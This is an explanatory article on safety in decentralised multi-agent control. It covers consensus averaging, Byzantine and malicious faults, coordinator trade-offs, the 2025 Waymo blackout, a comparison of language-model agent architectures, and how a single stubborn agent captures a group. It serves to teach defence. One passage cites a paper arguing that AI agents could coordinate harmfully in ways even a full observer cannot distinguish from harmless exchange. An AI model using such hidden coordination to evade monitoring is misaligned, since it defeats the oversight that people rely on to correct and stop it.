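# Safety of Decentralised Multi-Agent Control Without a Central Coordinator

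## Agents without a coordinator: the basic terms

In decentralised multi-agent control, each machine or program in a group acts on what it senses and what nearby members send it. The group has no central coordinator, that is, no single component that collects information from all members and sends them commands. Warehouse robots, sensor networks, vehicle formations and power grids can all work this way.

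*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) traces research on how such groups reach agreement to 1960s work in management science and statistics on groups of human experts. The same problem became a foundation of distributed computing, the study of many computers working on one task, and control engineers later took it up for moving vehicles. Safety is a concern for two reasons. The rules may lead machines that all work correctly into a collision or a standstill. A member may also break down or be taken over by an attacker while the others go on using its messages.

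### A meeting point for ten robots

Suppose ten robots stand 5 metres apart along a warehouse aisle, from robot 1 at the 5-metre mark to robot 10 at 50 metres, and have to gather at one point. With a coordinator, this takes a single exchange of messages. Every robot reports its position, and the coordinator calculates the average, 27.5 metres, and sends it to all ten.

A coordinator can do much less than this. *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each robot plans its own path and sends it to a central node. The node looks for conflicting paths, lets one robot through and orders the others to stop outside the contested area. The planning is decentralised, but the system still has a central coordinator because the robots depend on a single node that receives every path.

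In the version without a coordinator, each robot has a radio with a range of 10 metres. Robot 5, at the 25-metre mark, can exchange messages only with robots 3, 4, 6 and 7. Each robot starts with its own position as its proposal. In every round it broadcasts its proposal, receives the proposals of the robots in range, and adopts the average of theirs and its own. Robot 1 starts with 5, receives 10 and 15, and changes its proposal to 10. The ten proposals draw closer each round and settle at 27.5 metres, the coordinator's answer, although no robot receives messages from more than four others.

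The robots in this example are agents. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) uses the word for anything that can sense or communicate and has some computing power, whether or not it can also move or act on its surroundings. A fixed thermometer with a radio is therefore an agent. Agent *j* is a neighbour of agent *i* if *i* receives information from *j*, by message or by observation. The relation can be one-way, as when a robot with a forward-facing camera sees the robot ahead, which cannot see behind itself. The network is the full set of these neighbour relations, and it changes as robots move in and out of range.

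An update rule is the procedure by which an agent computes its next value or action from its own state and its neighbours' messages. In symbols:

$$x_i(t+1) = F_i\big(x_i(t),\ \{x_j(t) : j \in N_i(t)\}\big)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent *i*'s value in round *t*, which may be a position, a measurement or a vote. The set of its neighbours in that round is $N_i(t)$, and $F_i$ is the rule the designer fixed beforehand. A normal agent is one that follows its rule.

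Consensus means that all normal agents settle on the same value. LeBlanc and colleagues note that some consensus tasks are stricter than others. Any common value may do, or the value may have to lie within a permitted set or equal a particular function of the starting values, such as their average. For example, robots that only need to gather can meet at any point with enough room, but sensors that report a building's mean temperature must agree on the average of their readings.

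In gossip, another style of communication, an agent contacts one randomly chosen partner instead of broadcasting to everyone in range. Robot 5 might pick robot 7, and both would then move to 30 metres, halfway between 25 and 35. Other pairs do the same, and agreement spreads over many meetings.

### Safety and progress

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a liveness property, or progress property, requires that some "good thing" eventually does. The standard account of this distinction is Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985). As *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) puts it, "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." For example, ten robots that never move satisfy a specification that forbids only collisions, but they will never gather.

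Failures of safety and progress differ in how they can be detected. A recording up to the moment of a collision is enough to prove that it happened, but no finite recording can prove that a robot will never arrive, because it may arrive later. To prove safety, one usually finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. For progress, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes using a function that keeps falling by at least one and guarantees the goal when it reaches zero. In the aisle, the number of robots still on their way would serve as this function, provided that the rule keeps it falling.

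Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, a tutorial on checking algorithms, notes that "this happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property, since a finite recording can refute it. Sources also differ on how to classify freedom from deadlock, the state in which agents block one another permanently. Alpern and Schneider list it among the safety properties, with deadlock as the bad thing. Robotics papers generally put it under liveness, because deadlocked robots fail to arrive. This usage is more convenient for groups that move.

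When robots stay safe but stop making progress, the cause is usually deadlock. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses robots that combine a controller for reaching a goal with a second controller for avoiding collisions. Two robots heading towards each other stop short of their goals and stay there until something intervenes, because any move that favoured the goal would violate the safety constraint. Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, trace many such cases to symmetry. Two robots reach a doorway at nearly the same time and speed, each gives way to the other, and both stall because they have no convention or central authority to break the tie. Livelock is a related failure, which Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, describe as repeated adjustment of motion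 without progress.

Robots that drive straight to their goals and ignore everything in between have the opposite defect. Most may arrive, but some will crash on the way.

The distinction applies to agreement on a number as well as to movement. LeBlanc and colleagues require the normal agents to converge on one value. Their safety condition is that no normal agent's value may ever leave the range of the normal agents' starting values. This matters when an agent acts on its current value before agreement is complete. If forklifts cross the aisle at 60 metres, a robot should not set off towards a proposal of 60, even if a later round would have corrected it. With a starting range of 5 to 50 metres, the condition prevents this. It does not protect against a dangerous point that is already inside the starting range.

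### What the neighbours of a faulty agent see

Faults are more or less severe depending on how much the faulty agent may do. In the first round in the aisle, for example, robot 5 should broadcast its position, 25 metres. Its four neighbours might receive the following numbers.

| State of robot 5 | Robot 3 receives | Robot 4 receives | Robot 6 receives | Robot 7 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
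| Crashed | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Malicious | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Byzantine | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

In a crash failure, the mildest kind, the agent stops acting and sending messages. If robots broadcast in fixed rounds, the neighbours can notice the missing messages. If they rely on cameras, a crash is harder to recognise, because a crashed robot 5 standing at the 25-metre mark looks the same as it would if it were waiting. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) assumes that other robots cannot detect a crash at all.

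A malicious agent can depart from its update rule at will, but it shows all its neighbours the same value at any one time. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) justifies this restriction for wireless sensor networks and robot groups, where agents learn about each other through broadcasts or by sight, so everyone in range gets the same information. LeBlanc and colleagues allow the attacker to know the full network, every agent's value and update rule, and the plans of any other attackers. In the table, robots 3 and 4 both receive 95, so comparing the values they received would reveal no discrepancy. The value looks odd only because it is far from the others, and it would not stand out if robot 5 had broadcast 45 instead.

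A Byzantine agent can also send different information to different neighbours. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The story represents computer components that malfunction and give conflicting information to different parts of a system, so a Byzantine fault can occur without hostile intent.

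Both numbers that robot 5 sends in the last row are plausible, since one robot does stand at 5 metres and another at 50. A neighbour that checks only its own messages therefore cannot detect the fault. Forwarding the messages reveals the conflict without identifying the faulty robot. Robot 4 received 5, and robot 6 reports that it received 50. Either robot 5 sent two different numbers or robot 6 is faulty and altered the number it forwarded, and robot 4 cannot tell which. Lamport and colleagues' impossibility result for three generals, one of them a traitor, rests on this ambiguity.

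The Byzantine class contains the other two. A Byzantine agent may do nothing and so look like a crashed one, and Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, note that every malicious agent is Byzantine but not the reverse. A rule that withstands Byzantine agents therefore withstands the milder faults too, under the same assumptions about the network. However, some tasks that are possible with crash faults are impossible with Byzantine ones, so designing for the worst case is not always an option. *Wait-Free Gathering of Mobile Robots* (2012) gives a procedure by which the working robots can gather after any number of others have crashed, as long as they can count the robots at a single spot and share a sense of left and right. One Byzantine robot among three makes gathering impossible.

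### How many faults, and where

Guarantees against faults usually specify a number, *f*, the largest number of faulty agents that a rule is designed to withstand. The designer picks *f* in advance, on the assumption that no more than *f* agents will be faulty. If more are faulty, the guarantee no longer holds, quite possibly without any visible sign.

The limit can apply to the whole network or to each agent's neighbourhood, and a neighbourhood limit can allow many more faulty agents. With *f* = 1 for the whole network, at most one of the ten robots may be faulty. With *f* = 1 for each neighbourhood, no normal robot may have more than one faulty neighbour. Robots 3 and 8 could then both be faulty, because no robot is in radio range of both. In an aisle of a hundred robots with the same spacing and range, every fifth robot could be faulty, twenty in all, without breaking the neighbourhood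 limit.

The neighbourhood limit forbids clusters of faulty robots. If robots 3 and 4 both fail, robot 5 has two faulty neighbours and the limit is broken, whereas a whole-network limit of two allows any pair to fail. An attacker who can choose targets might well choose adjacent robots, and a local accident such as a flooded bay might also disable adjacent ones. Liao and colleagues also list a version that caps the share of faulty neighbours instead of the number, so an agent with twenty neighbours may have more faulty ones than an agent with four.

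### Emergent properties, and the question they raise

The figure 27.5 follows from the update rule, the starting positions and the network, and anyone who has those can calculate it beforehand, although no robot in the aisle starts with it and the rule does not contain it. In the control literature, an "emergent" property is a property of the group that one can derive from the local rules. Franceschelli (2010), in a thesis on consensus and gossip algorithms, describes consensus itself as an emergent behaviour of local interaction rules.

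Safety can be emergent in the same sense. In the controller that Sinhmar and colleagues propose, each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed. It observes nearby robots and estimates when each will enter and leave the stretch where their paths cross. If the time windows overlap, the conflict changes an internal number, and the robot speeds up when that number is positive and slows down when it is negative. The earlier robot tends to speed up and the later one to slow down. Once the conflict becomes critical, these changes reinforce one another, so a tiny difference in arrival times grows into a definite order of passing. No robot stores that order or sends a message about it. Sinhmar and colleagues derive conditions on sensing range, response times and motor limits under which the robots neither collide nor get stuck, and they test the controller in simulations and on hardware.

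Such a derivation starts from the rule that the agents follow, but a faulty agent may follow a different one. A coordinator might compare all the agents' reports and exclude the faulty one. Liao and colleagues consider it impractical to identify every attack in a large network without a coordinator, because the other agents would have to handle a great deal of information to find and isolate the faulty ones. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore look for update rules that limit the influence of faulty agents without prior knowledge of which ones they are. The designer can then build protection only into each agent's own rule, and the central question of the field is what that rule must contain for the group to stay safe.

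## What a central coordinator gives and what it costs

The ten robots in the aisle gather at 27.5 metres with or without a coordinator. The two arrangements differ in who holds the information along the way, how many messages it takes to find the meeting point, and how long the robots wait for it.

### The two control loops

Masoud (2016), in *Decentralized, Self-organizing, Potential field-based Control for Individually-motivated, Mobile Agents*, describes centralised and decentralised control loops for robots that share a workspace. In the centralised loop, a central agent has a two-way link to every member and observes the members and their surroundings. It searches the group's possible combinations of actions for one that brings every member to its goal without conflict. It then sends each member a timed sequence of instructions, which the member carries out without checking. In the decentralised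 loop, each agent senses its own surroundings, decides for itself and moves, and coordination results from these separate decisions. Masoud's definition is strict because his agents watch their neighbours but send no messages, unlike the averaging robots in the aisle.

With a coordinator, each robot sends one report and receives one reply, so ten robots need 20 messages and a hundred need 200. Either way, the robots wait for only one round trip, as long as the coordinator can keep up with the reports.

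Averaging between neighbours takes far more messages. Each round takes ten broadcasts, and the robots need 23 rounds to bring all ten proposals within a metre of 27.5. They therefore send 230 messages to get roughly the result that the coordinator gets exactly with 20. For robots in a line, the number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the number of robots, so a hundred robots with the same spacing and radio range need more than 5,000 rounds to come within a metre of their average. A longer radio range reduces the number of rounds. If every robot can hear every other, one round is enough, but each of the hundred must process 99 messages, or 9,900 for the group.

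Local rules do much better when a decision concerns only nearby agents. A robot that detects an obstacle two metres ahead can brake at once, whatever the size of the group. If it depended on the coordinator, it would have to report the obstacle and wait for a command.

The coordinator also needs time to compute. An average takes one sum, but planning paths that don't conflict is harder, because moving one robot's path to resolve a conflict may create another. Masoud points out that the general planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. The computation for his own local controller grows linearly with the number of agents. This comparison somewhat favours decentralisation, which Masoud is arguing for, because he guarantees success only in workspaces whose shape meets a condition, whereas the coordinator's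 worst case covers every workspace. A coordinator can also do less than full planning. The virtual traffic lights of Gupta and colleagues only decide which robot goes first and leave path planning to the robots.

### What the coordinator makes easy, and what it exposes

Robots that follow a coordinator all act on the same number, while robots that use averaging hold different numbers until they agree. After two rounds of averaging, robot 1 proposes 12.5 metres and robot 10 proposes 42.5. These differences do little harm if the robots wait for agreement before they move, but they do more harm if two robots each assign themselves the last free charging point. A coordinator can prevent this by keeping a single list of which robot has which point. However, its information may be out of date because, as Masoud notes, conditions can change between when it starts planning and when the agents receive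 their instructions.

A coordinator also lets people check the work and stop it from one place. The coordinator can compare all the reports before anyone acts on them, and an operator who wants to halt the robots needs to reach only one machine.

The drawback is that every robot depends on the central coordinator. If it crashes, all ten robots lose their instructions at once. If an attacker takes it over, the attacker controls the whole group, because the robots do not check the commands they receive.

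False reports from the robots are another danger. Suppose robot 5 reports 350 metres instead of 25. The average becomes 60 metres, and the coordinator sends all ten robots to the spot where the forklifts cross. A coordinator programmed with the length of the aisle can reject 350 as impossible, but it can't reject 45 on that basis, and a report of 45 moves the meeting point to 29.5 metres. Because the coordinator can compare all ten reports, it is better placed to detect a false one than any single robot, but a false report that passes its checks affects the whole group in one step.

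The coordinator may also receive more requests than it can handle. Suppose 70 people answer questions from a fleet and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they clear 140 questions a minute. At 130 questions a minute, vehicles hardly wait. At 160, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes 200 vehicles are waiting.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something of this kind happened to the robotaxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025. Its cars drive themselves, but a car requests advice from a remote team when its software is uncertain how to proceed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The remote team does not take over the driving. The fleet thus combines local control with a shared remote service.

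That day a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and that the outage caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests. The requests formed a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo repeated this explanation to the state regulator in January. The account is Waymo's own, but it is compatible with the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure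 in the cars.

A City Hall hearing in March 2026 showed the scale of the disruption. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars entered the area without power, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The city's emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that a Waymo car had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

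On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and places, and a small team can handle every request. A power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing the same help at once, so a service that copes with the average load may still fail. The waiting cars stayed safe in the narrow sense, but they stopped making progress and held up an ambulance crew behind them.

Hundreds of cars depended on Waymo's shared service, but it may also have lacked the overall picture that a central coordinator usually has. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars before others could move. This is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as an independent case.

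Waymo did have a way to stop its cars centrally. After Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road, the company instructed its fleet to pull over and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo also suspended its San Francisco service in November 2026 because cars were getting stuck on flooded streets. The stoppage of at least 100 Baidu robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan in March 2026 may not be comparable, because the police told Reuters (2026) only of a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation.

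### Life without a centre

A group under local rules can keep working after losing a member. If robot 5 crashes, robots 4 and 6 are still within radio range of each other, and the remaining nine can gather at a slightly different point. In Masoud's design, when an agent joins or leaves, only the agents near it have to adjust. If some agents fail unexpectedly, he expects the rest to reach their targets "with a high probability". This depends on which agents fail. If robots 5 and 6 both crash, robots 4 and 7 are 15 metres apart, too far for their radios, so the network splits in two and each half gathers on its own.

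Without a central coordinator, a group mainly loses information about the system as a whole. No robot in the aisle has information on how many others there are, whether they all still work, or whether the group has finished. Partial information can cause the deadlocks described earlier, and it reduces efficiency when agents duplicate work because they cannot observe one another.

Working without a central coordinator also makes faults harder to correct. Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, simulated a neighbourhood power grid in which software agents ran wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households. Together, the agents tried to make the best use of the neighbourhood's own electricity. An attack falsified the power values in one compromised agent's messages, which pushed the quality of the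 group's solution outside its normal range. Frost and Nieße compared two ways of removing that agent. Under central control, the controller sent every other agent a new list of communication links that left out the compromised agent. Under decentralised control, the controller that learned of the attack cut its own contact with the agent and warned its neighbours, which then warned theirs.

Both methods brought the solution back into its normal range, and neither made the optimisation noticeably slower. However, the warnings between neighbours sometimes pushed the number of messages above its normal limits. A group without a central controller also had more trouble reassigning the excluded agent's work. A central controller can hand a solar installation to another agent, but a local one often knows too little about the other agents to do so.

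The experiment favours decentralised correction in one respect, because both controllers received their alarms from a detection system that included a central observer with data from the whole grid. A group with no centre would have to find the culprit itself, and would then face the ambiguity of the Byzantine generals problem. Passing on warnings without proof lets a malicious agent accuse an honest neighbour.

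Detection from the centre also has limits. In earlier work that Frost and Nieße summarise, no arrangement of observers could reliably detect the false values without reading the messages, and observers that each watched a single agent did best. Reading every message may not be enough when AI agents communicate in free-form language. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that harmful coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless exchange even to an observer who sees all communication. The paper presents this as a warning about threats that are not yet widely observed.

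### Stopping a group that has no centre

Stopping such a group is harder than correcting it. No component has a link to every agent, so a stop order must pass from neighbour to neighbour. In the aisle it travels at most two places per round, so an order given to robot 1 takes at least five rounds to reach robot 10 and at least 50 to reach the last robot in an aisle of 100. The robots at the far end keep moving until the order reaches them.

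The designer also has to decide whose stop order a robot should obey. If a robot stops whenever one neighbour tells it to, a single malicious robot can halt the whole group. A robot could instead stop only if the operator orders it to directly or if two of its neighbours announce that they have stopped. This rule prevents one malicious robot from halting the group, but it also lets one silent robot block a genuine order. For example, if the operator stops robots 1 and 2, robots 3 and 4 also stop. But if robot 5 is faulty and ignores the order, robot 6 hears from only one stopped neighbour, robot 4, and robots 6 to 10 keep going.

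A digital signature that only the operator can produce removes this dilemma. Robots can relay a signed order but cannot forge one, so a single copy is enough, and robot 4 can pass it to robot 6 directly. However, the operator's secret key becomes a central component, and anyone who steals it can stop the fleet. A faulty robot can also ignore a genuine order. To learn whether every robot has stopped, the operator needs the robots to send confirmations back along the same chain, and a missing confirmation may mean that a robot is still moving or only that a radio is broken.

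Agents in Masoud's scheme exchange no messages, so they cannot relay an operator's command to one another. The operator would need a separate channel to each agent, or a signal in the environment that every agent can sense and has been programmed in advance to respond to.

### A measured comparison with language-model agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangements on a different kind of agent, programs in which a large language model plans and uses tools such as web search. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, which combine five architectures with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same across architectures,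 so a team of agents had to share roughly the amount available to a single agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared.

In the independent architecture, agents work separately and a final component joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised one, all agents debate over several rounds and then settle on an answer. The centralised one has an orchestrator, a coordinating agent that divides the task and checks the results. The hybrid one also has an orchestrator, but allows some direct communication between the other agents.

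| Architecture | Extra reasoning turns compared with a single agent | Trace-level error amplification | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The amplification factors are estimates, based on each run's logs, of how much extra computing work coordination failures caused. They do not count wrong answers. Independent agents had an amplification factor of 17.2, but they failed on 63.0% of tasks on average, against 53.4% for a single agent, which is 1.18 times as many. The decentralised groups had a higher amplification factor than the centralised ones and still had a slightly higher success rate.

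Results varied by task far more than these averages suggest. Compared with a single agent, they ranged from a gain of 80.8% for centralised teams in financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% for independent agents in Minecraft planning. A financial question is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Decentralised teams did nearly as well as centralised ones on this task, gaining 74.5%. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short chain in which each step depends on the one before, so a team uses its budget on messages about steps that one agent could take alone. Every multi-agent architecture lost at least 39% in Minecraft planning.

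Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success from language model capability, task properties and coordination measurements. It explained about 37% of the variation in results on configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version, which used only model capability, number of tools and number of agents, reached 0.360. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own once the model included the other measurements. The full model did better at ranking architectures, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. The study therefore gives better support for matching the architecture to the task than for treating the error amplification factors of 4.4 and 17.2 as fixed values.

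The study also supports no conclusion about attackers, because it measured normal agents that make mistakes, not malicious or Byzantine ones. The errors that Kim and colleagues classified were contradictions, accumulated arithmetic mistakes, forgotten context and misunderstandings between agents. An orchestrator that catches a slip in a calculation may still accept a false figure that a malicious agent chose because it looks right.

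### Combining the two

Frost and Nieße propose a hybrid with two levels. Each agent has its own observer, which may read private local data, while a central observer monitors system-wide traffic without seeing message contents. When a local controller finds a compromised agent, it immediately warns its neighbours and informs the centre, which can reconfigure the network and reassign the lost work. This lets the neighbours respond without waiting for the centre, and spares the centre from collecting every household's data. Frost and Nieße report measurements only for the purely central and purely decentralised controllers, so their case for combining the two is based on the design rather than on measurements of the hybrid.

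Waymo moved its own hybrid towards more local control after the power cut. In a regional outage, the company can now send one message to the fleet so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its product director told the hearing that Wang covered. The centre tells the cars that the outage is regional, which it is best placed to know, and each car decides what to do at its own junction. The message replaces hundreds of requests for help, but it also matters more, because a false report of an outage would now reach every car.

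Adding connections between agents to a centralised team does not necessarily improve it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, hybrid teams, which combine a coordinator with peer communication, needed the most turns and had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised and 3.2% for decentralised teams. An agent that receives instructions from a coordinator and suggestions from peers needs a rule for which to follow.

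### Which arrangement suits which task

A central coordinator suits a group of agents when one machine or team can serve the whole group even at the busiest times, the communication links rarely fail, and the agents can wait safely for an answer. It is most useful when the parts of a decision must fit together exactly, as when each robot needs a different charging point, and when people must be able to stop everything quickly.

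Local rules suit large or changing groups in which most decisions concern only neighbours and a reply from the centre would come too late. They also help where privacy or regulation keeps data from leaving each site, as in Frost and Nieße's power grid. However, the whole group takes longer to agree, and the designer has to decide before deployment how agents will recognise a stop order.

A hybrid of central and local control makes sense when agents must react locally but someone still needs to monitor or stop the whole system. It works only if each agent can stay safe and keep out of the way when the central coordinator stops responding. For language-model agents, Kim and colleagues found that when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding others tends to help little or make results worse. In that case, a single agent may be the better choice.

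## How one bad agent steers a group that averages

In every round, the robots in the aisle adopt the average of their own proposal and their neighbours'. This is a simple case of linear averaging, in which an agent's next value is a weighted mean of the values it holds and receives:

$$x_i(t+1) = w_{ii}\,x_i(t) + \sum_{j \in N_i} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ determines how much agent *j*'s value counts for agent *i*. No weight is negative, and the weights each agent assigns add up to 1. For example, a robot that treats its own value and those of its four neighbours equally gives each a weight of one fifth.

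### When averaging reaches consensus

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) uses the same rule to model how people influence one another's opinions. If the weights stay fixed and all agents are normal, consensus requires at least one root, an agent whose value can reach every other agent directly or through intermediaries. Without a root, the network contains separate groups that never influence each other. The values must also not cycle. For example, two agents that start with 0 and 10 and always adopt each other's value will swap values forever. Giving every agent some weight on its own value prevents this.

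The agents then agree on a value that may differ from the plain average. If every link works both ways and each agent weights all its values equally, an agent's influence on the result is proportional to the number of values it averages. In a chain of three agents that start with 0, 12 and 0, the middle agent averages three values and the outer ones two each, so the group settles at 36/7, or about 5.1, rather than the plain average of 4. The ten robots reach exactly 27.5 only because their positions and links are symmetrical. To get the plain average in any such network, the designer can give every link the same weight, such as one fifth in the aisle, and have each robot put its remaining weight on its own value.

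### Three normal agents and one that never moves

Suppose three normal agents hold the values 2, 4 and 6. A fourth agent reports 100 in every round, whatever it receives. All four are connected to each other, and each normal agent gives every value a weight of one quarter. In the first round, each normal agent calculates (2 + 4 + 6 + 100)/4 = 28. In the second, it calculates (28 + 28 + 28 + 100)/4 = 46.

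| Step | Value of each normal agent | Gap to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 and 6 | 98, 96 and 94 |
| 1 | 28 | 72 |
| 2 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| 16 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

From the first step on, the gap shrinks by a quarter each time. The normal agents agree perfectly throughout, so a check for agreement alone would not detect a problem. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos (2011), in *Consensus in Networked Multi-Agent Systems with Adversaries*, therefore also require validity, meaning that the final value lies within the normal agents' starting range. Here the final value is outside that range.

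The fourth agent may be hostile, but a sensor whose reading has frozen at 100 would do the same damage.

A false value does more harm without a coordinator than with one. Robot 5's false report of 45 metres moved the coordinator's meeting point by only 2 metres, because the coordinator counted it once among ten reports. If robot 5 instead broadcasts 45 metres in every round to neighbours that average, they count the false value again each time, and all nine normal robots end up at 45 metres.

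### Why one stubborn agent is enough

Researchers call an agent that never changes its value stubborn. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019) separates the weights that ordinary agents give one another, collected in a matrix $Q$, from the weights they give the stubborn agent, collected in a vector $r$. If $s$ is the stubborn agent's value and $x(t)$ lists the others' values, the averaging rule becomes

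$$x(t+1) = Q\,x(t) + r\,s$$

Each agent's weights add up to 1, so subtracting $s$ from every value removes the second term. The gaps $d(t) = x(t) - s$ then follow

$$d(t+1) = Q\,d(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(t) = Q^t\,d(0)$$

An agent that listens to the stubborn one gives the others a total weight below 1, which shrinks its gap. An agent further away shrinks its gap later, once its neighbours' values have begun to move. In a group of *n* agents, the stubborn value reaches everyone it can within *n* − 1 steps. The largest gap therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor every *n* − 1 steps, so all the gaps fall to zero. The normal agents' starting values appear only in $d(0)$, and repeated multiplication by $Q$ removes their effect. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz, 2013) describes averaging by gossip as "entirely ruled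 by unreliable agents".

The stubborn agent captures everyone it can reach only if no source outside its influence also reaches them. *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* (2025) proves that agents that receive nothing from faulty agents, even indirectly, still reach the correct average of the values they use. In a connected network with two-way links, such as the aisle, no normal agent has this protection.

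With several stubborn agents, each normal agent ends at a weighted mean of the stubborn agents' values. If these values differ, the normal agents may not agree, so two attackers can prevent consensus as well as distort it. For example, in a chain of five agents where the two ends always report 0 and 100, the middle three settle at 25, 50 and 75, because each is then at the average of its own value and its neighbours'.

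An operator can also use the same effect legitimately, steering a group by holding one agent at a chosen value. *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices* (2014) notes that stubborn agents are also called leaders, depending on the context. Researchers have developed algorithms for choosing the leaders that the rest will follow fastest, and an attacker who knows the network could use these algorithms to choose which agents to take over.

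### More normal agents do not prevent capture

In a fully connected group with equal weights, adding normal agents slows the bad agent's capture of the group. With three normal agents, the gap shrinks by a quarter per step and halves within three steps. With nine, it shrinks by a tenth per step and halves within seven steps. With 99, it shrinks by a hundredth per step and takes 69 steps to halve. The gap still falls towards zero in all three cases.

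The delay also protects the group less than these figures suggest. Suppose 99 normal agents start between 2 and 6, with an average of 4, and one stubborn agent reports 100. The normal agents move to 4.96, then 5.91, then 6.85, so they leave their starting range on the third step. A malicious agent can move the group faster by varying its report. In the group of four, it could report 388 once to move the normal agents straight to 100, then report 100 to keep them there. Rejecting impossible values would block the 388 but not a false value within the permitted limits.

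LeBlanc and Koutsoukos simulated one adversary against 50 normal agents. The normal agents started at −1, −2 and so on down to −50, and the adversary tried to draw them above 20, into a region designated as unsafe. The adversary rose to 30 and then moved back and forth between 26 and 30. The 50 agents agreed almost at once and followed it into the unsafe region. A filter that discards extreme values kept the same group at −25.

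The group's size did not slow the adversary in this experiment. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos used continuous-time averaging, in which each agent changes its value at a rate equal to the sum of the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, without dividing by the number of neighbours. As a result, a single adversary pulls the group's average towards its own value at the same rate whether the group has five normal agents or 50.

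### The case for protection inside the rule

A stubborn agent captures the group quickly, which makes the capture hard to correct from outside. The three normal agents' values leave the range from 2 to 6 in the first step, before they have a second report from the fourth agent to compare with the first. In the aisle, a false proposal from robot 5 affects robot 10 within three rounds. A warning sent over the same radios travels at the same speed, so it cannot overtake a false value sent earlier.

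No robot sees the whole process. Robot 10 receives messages only from robots 8 and 9, never from robot 5. Robots 8 and 9 follow their rule correctly, so robot 10 has no faulty neighbour to distrust, but the averages they pass on already include robot 5's false value.

Removing the faulty agent later does not undo the damage. Suppose the three normal agents cut off the fourth after step 5, when they all hold 77.2. Averaging equal values doesn't change them, so the three agents stay at 77.2. To recover, they would need to have kept their starting values and to agree on when to restart. If the fourth agent had been normal for a while before it failed, they would also need to know when it went wrong, which an agent several links away cannot observe.

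A designer can avoid this by limiting in advance how far any neighbour can move an agent. Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz do so with two changes to averaging. Each agent stays tied to its starting value, and the pull from a neighbour no longer grows with distance. Formally, the agents look for the values that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(x_i - x_i(0)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{\text{links}} |x_i - x_j|$$

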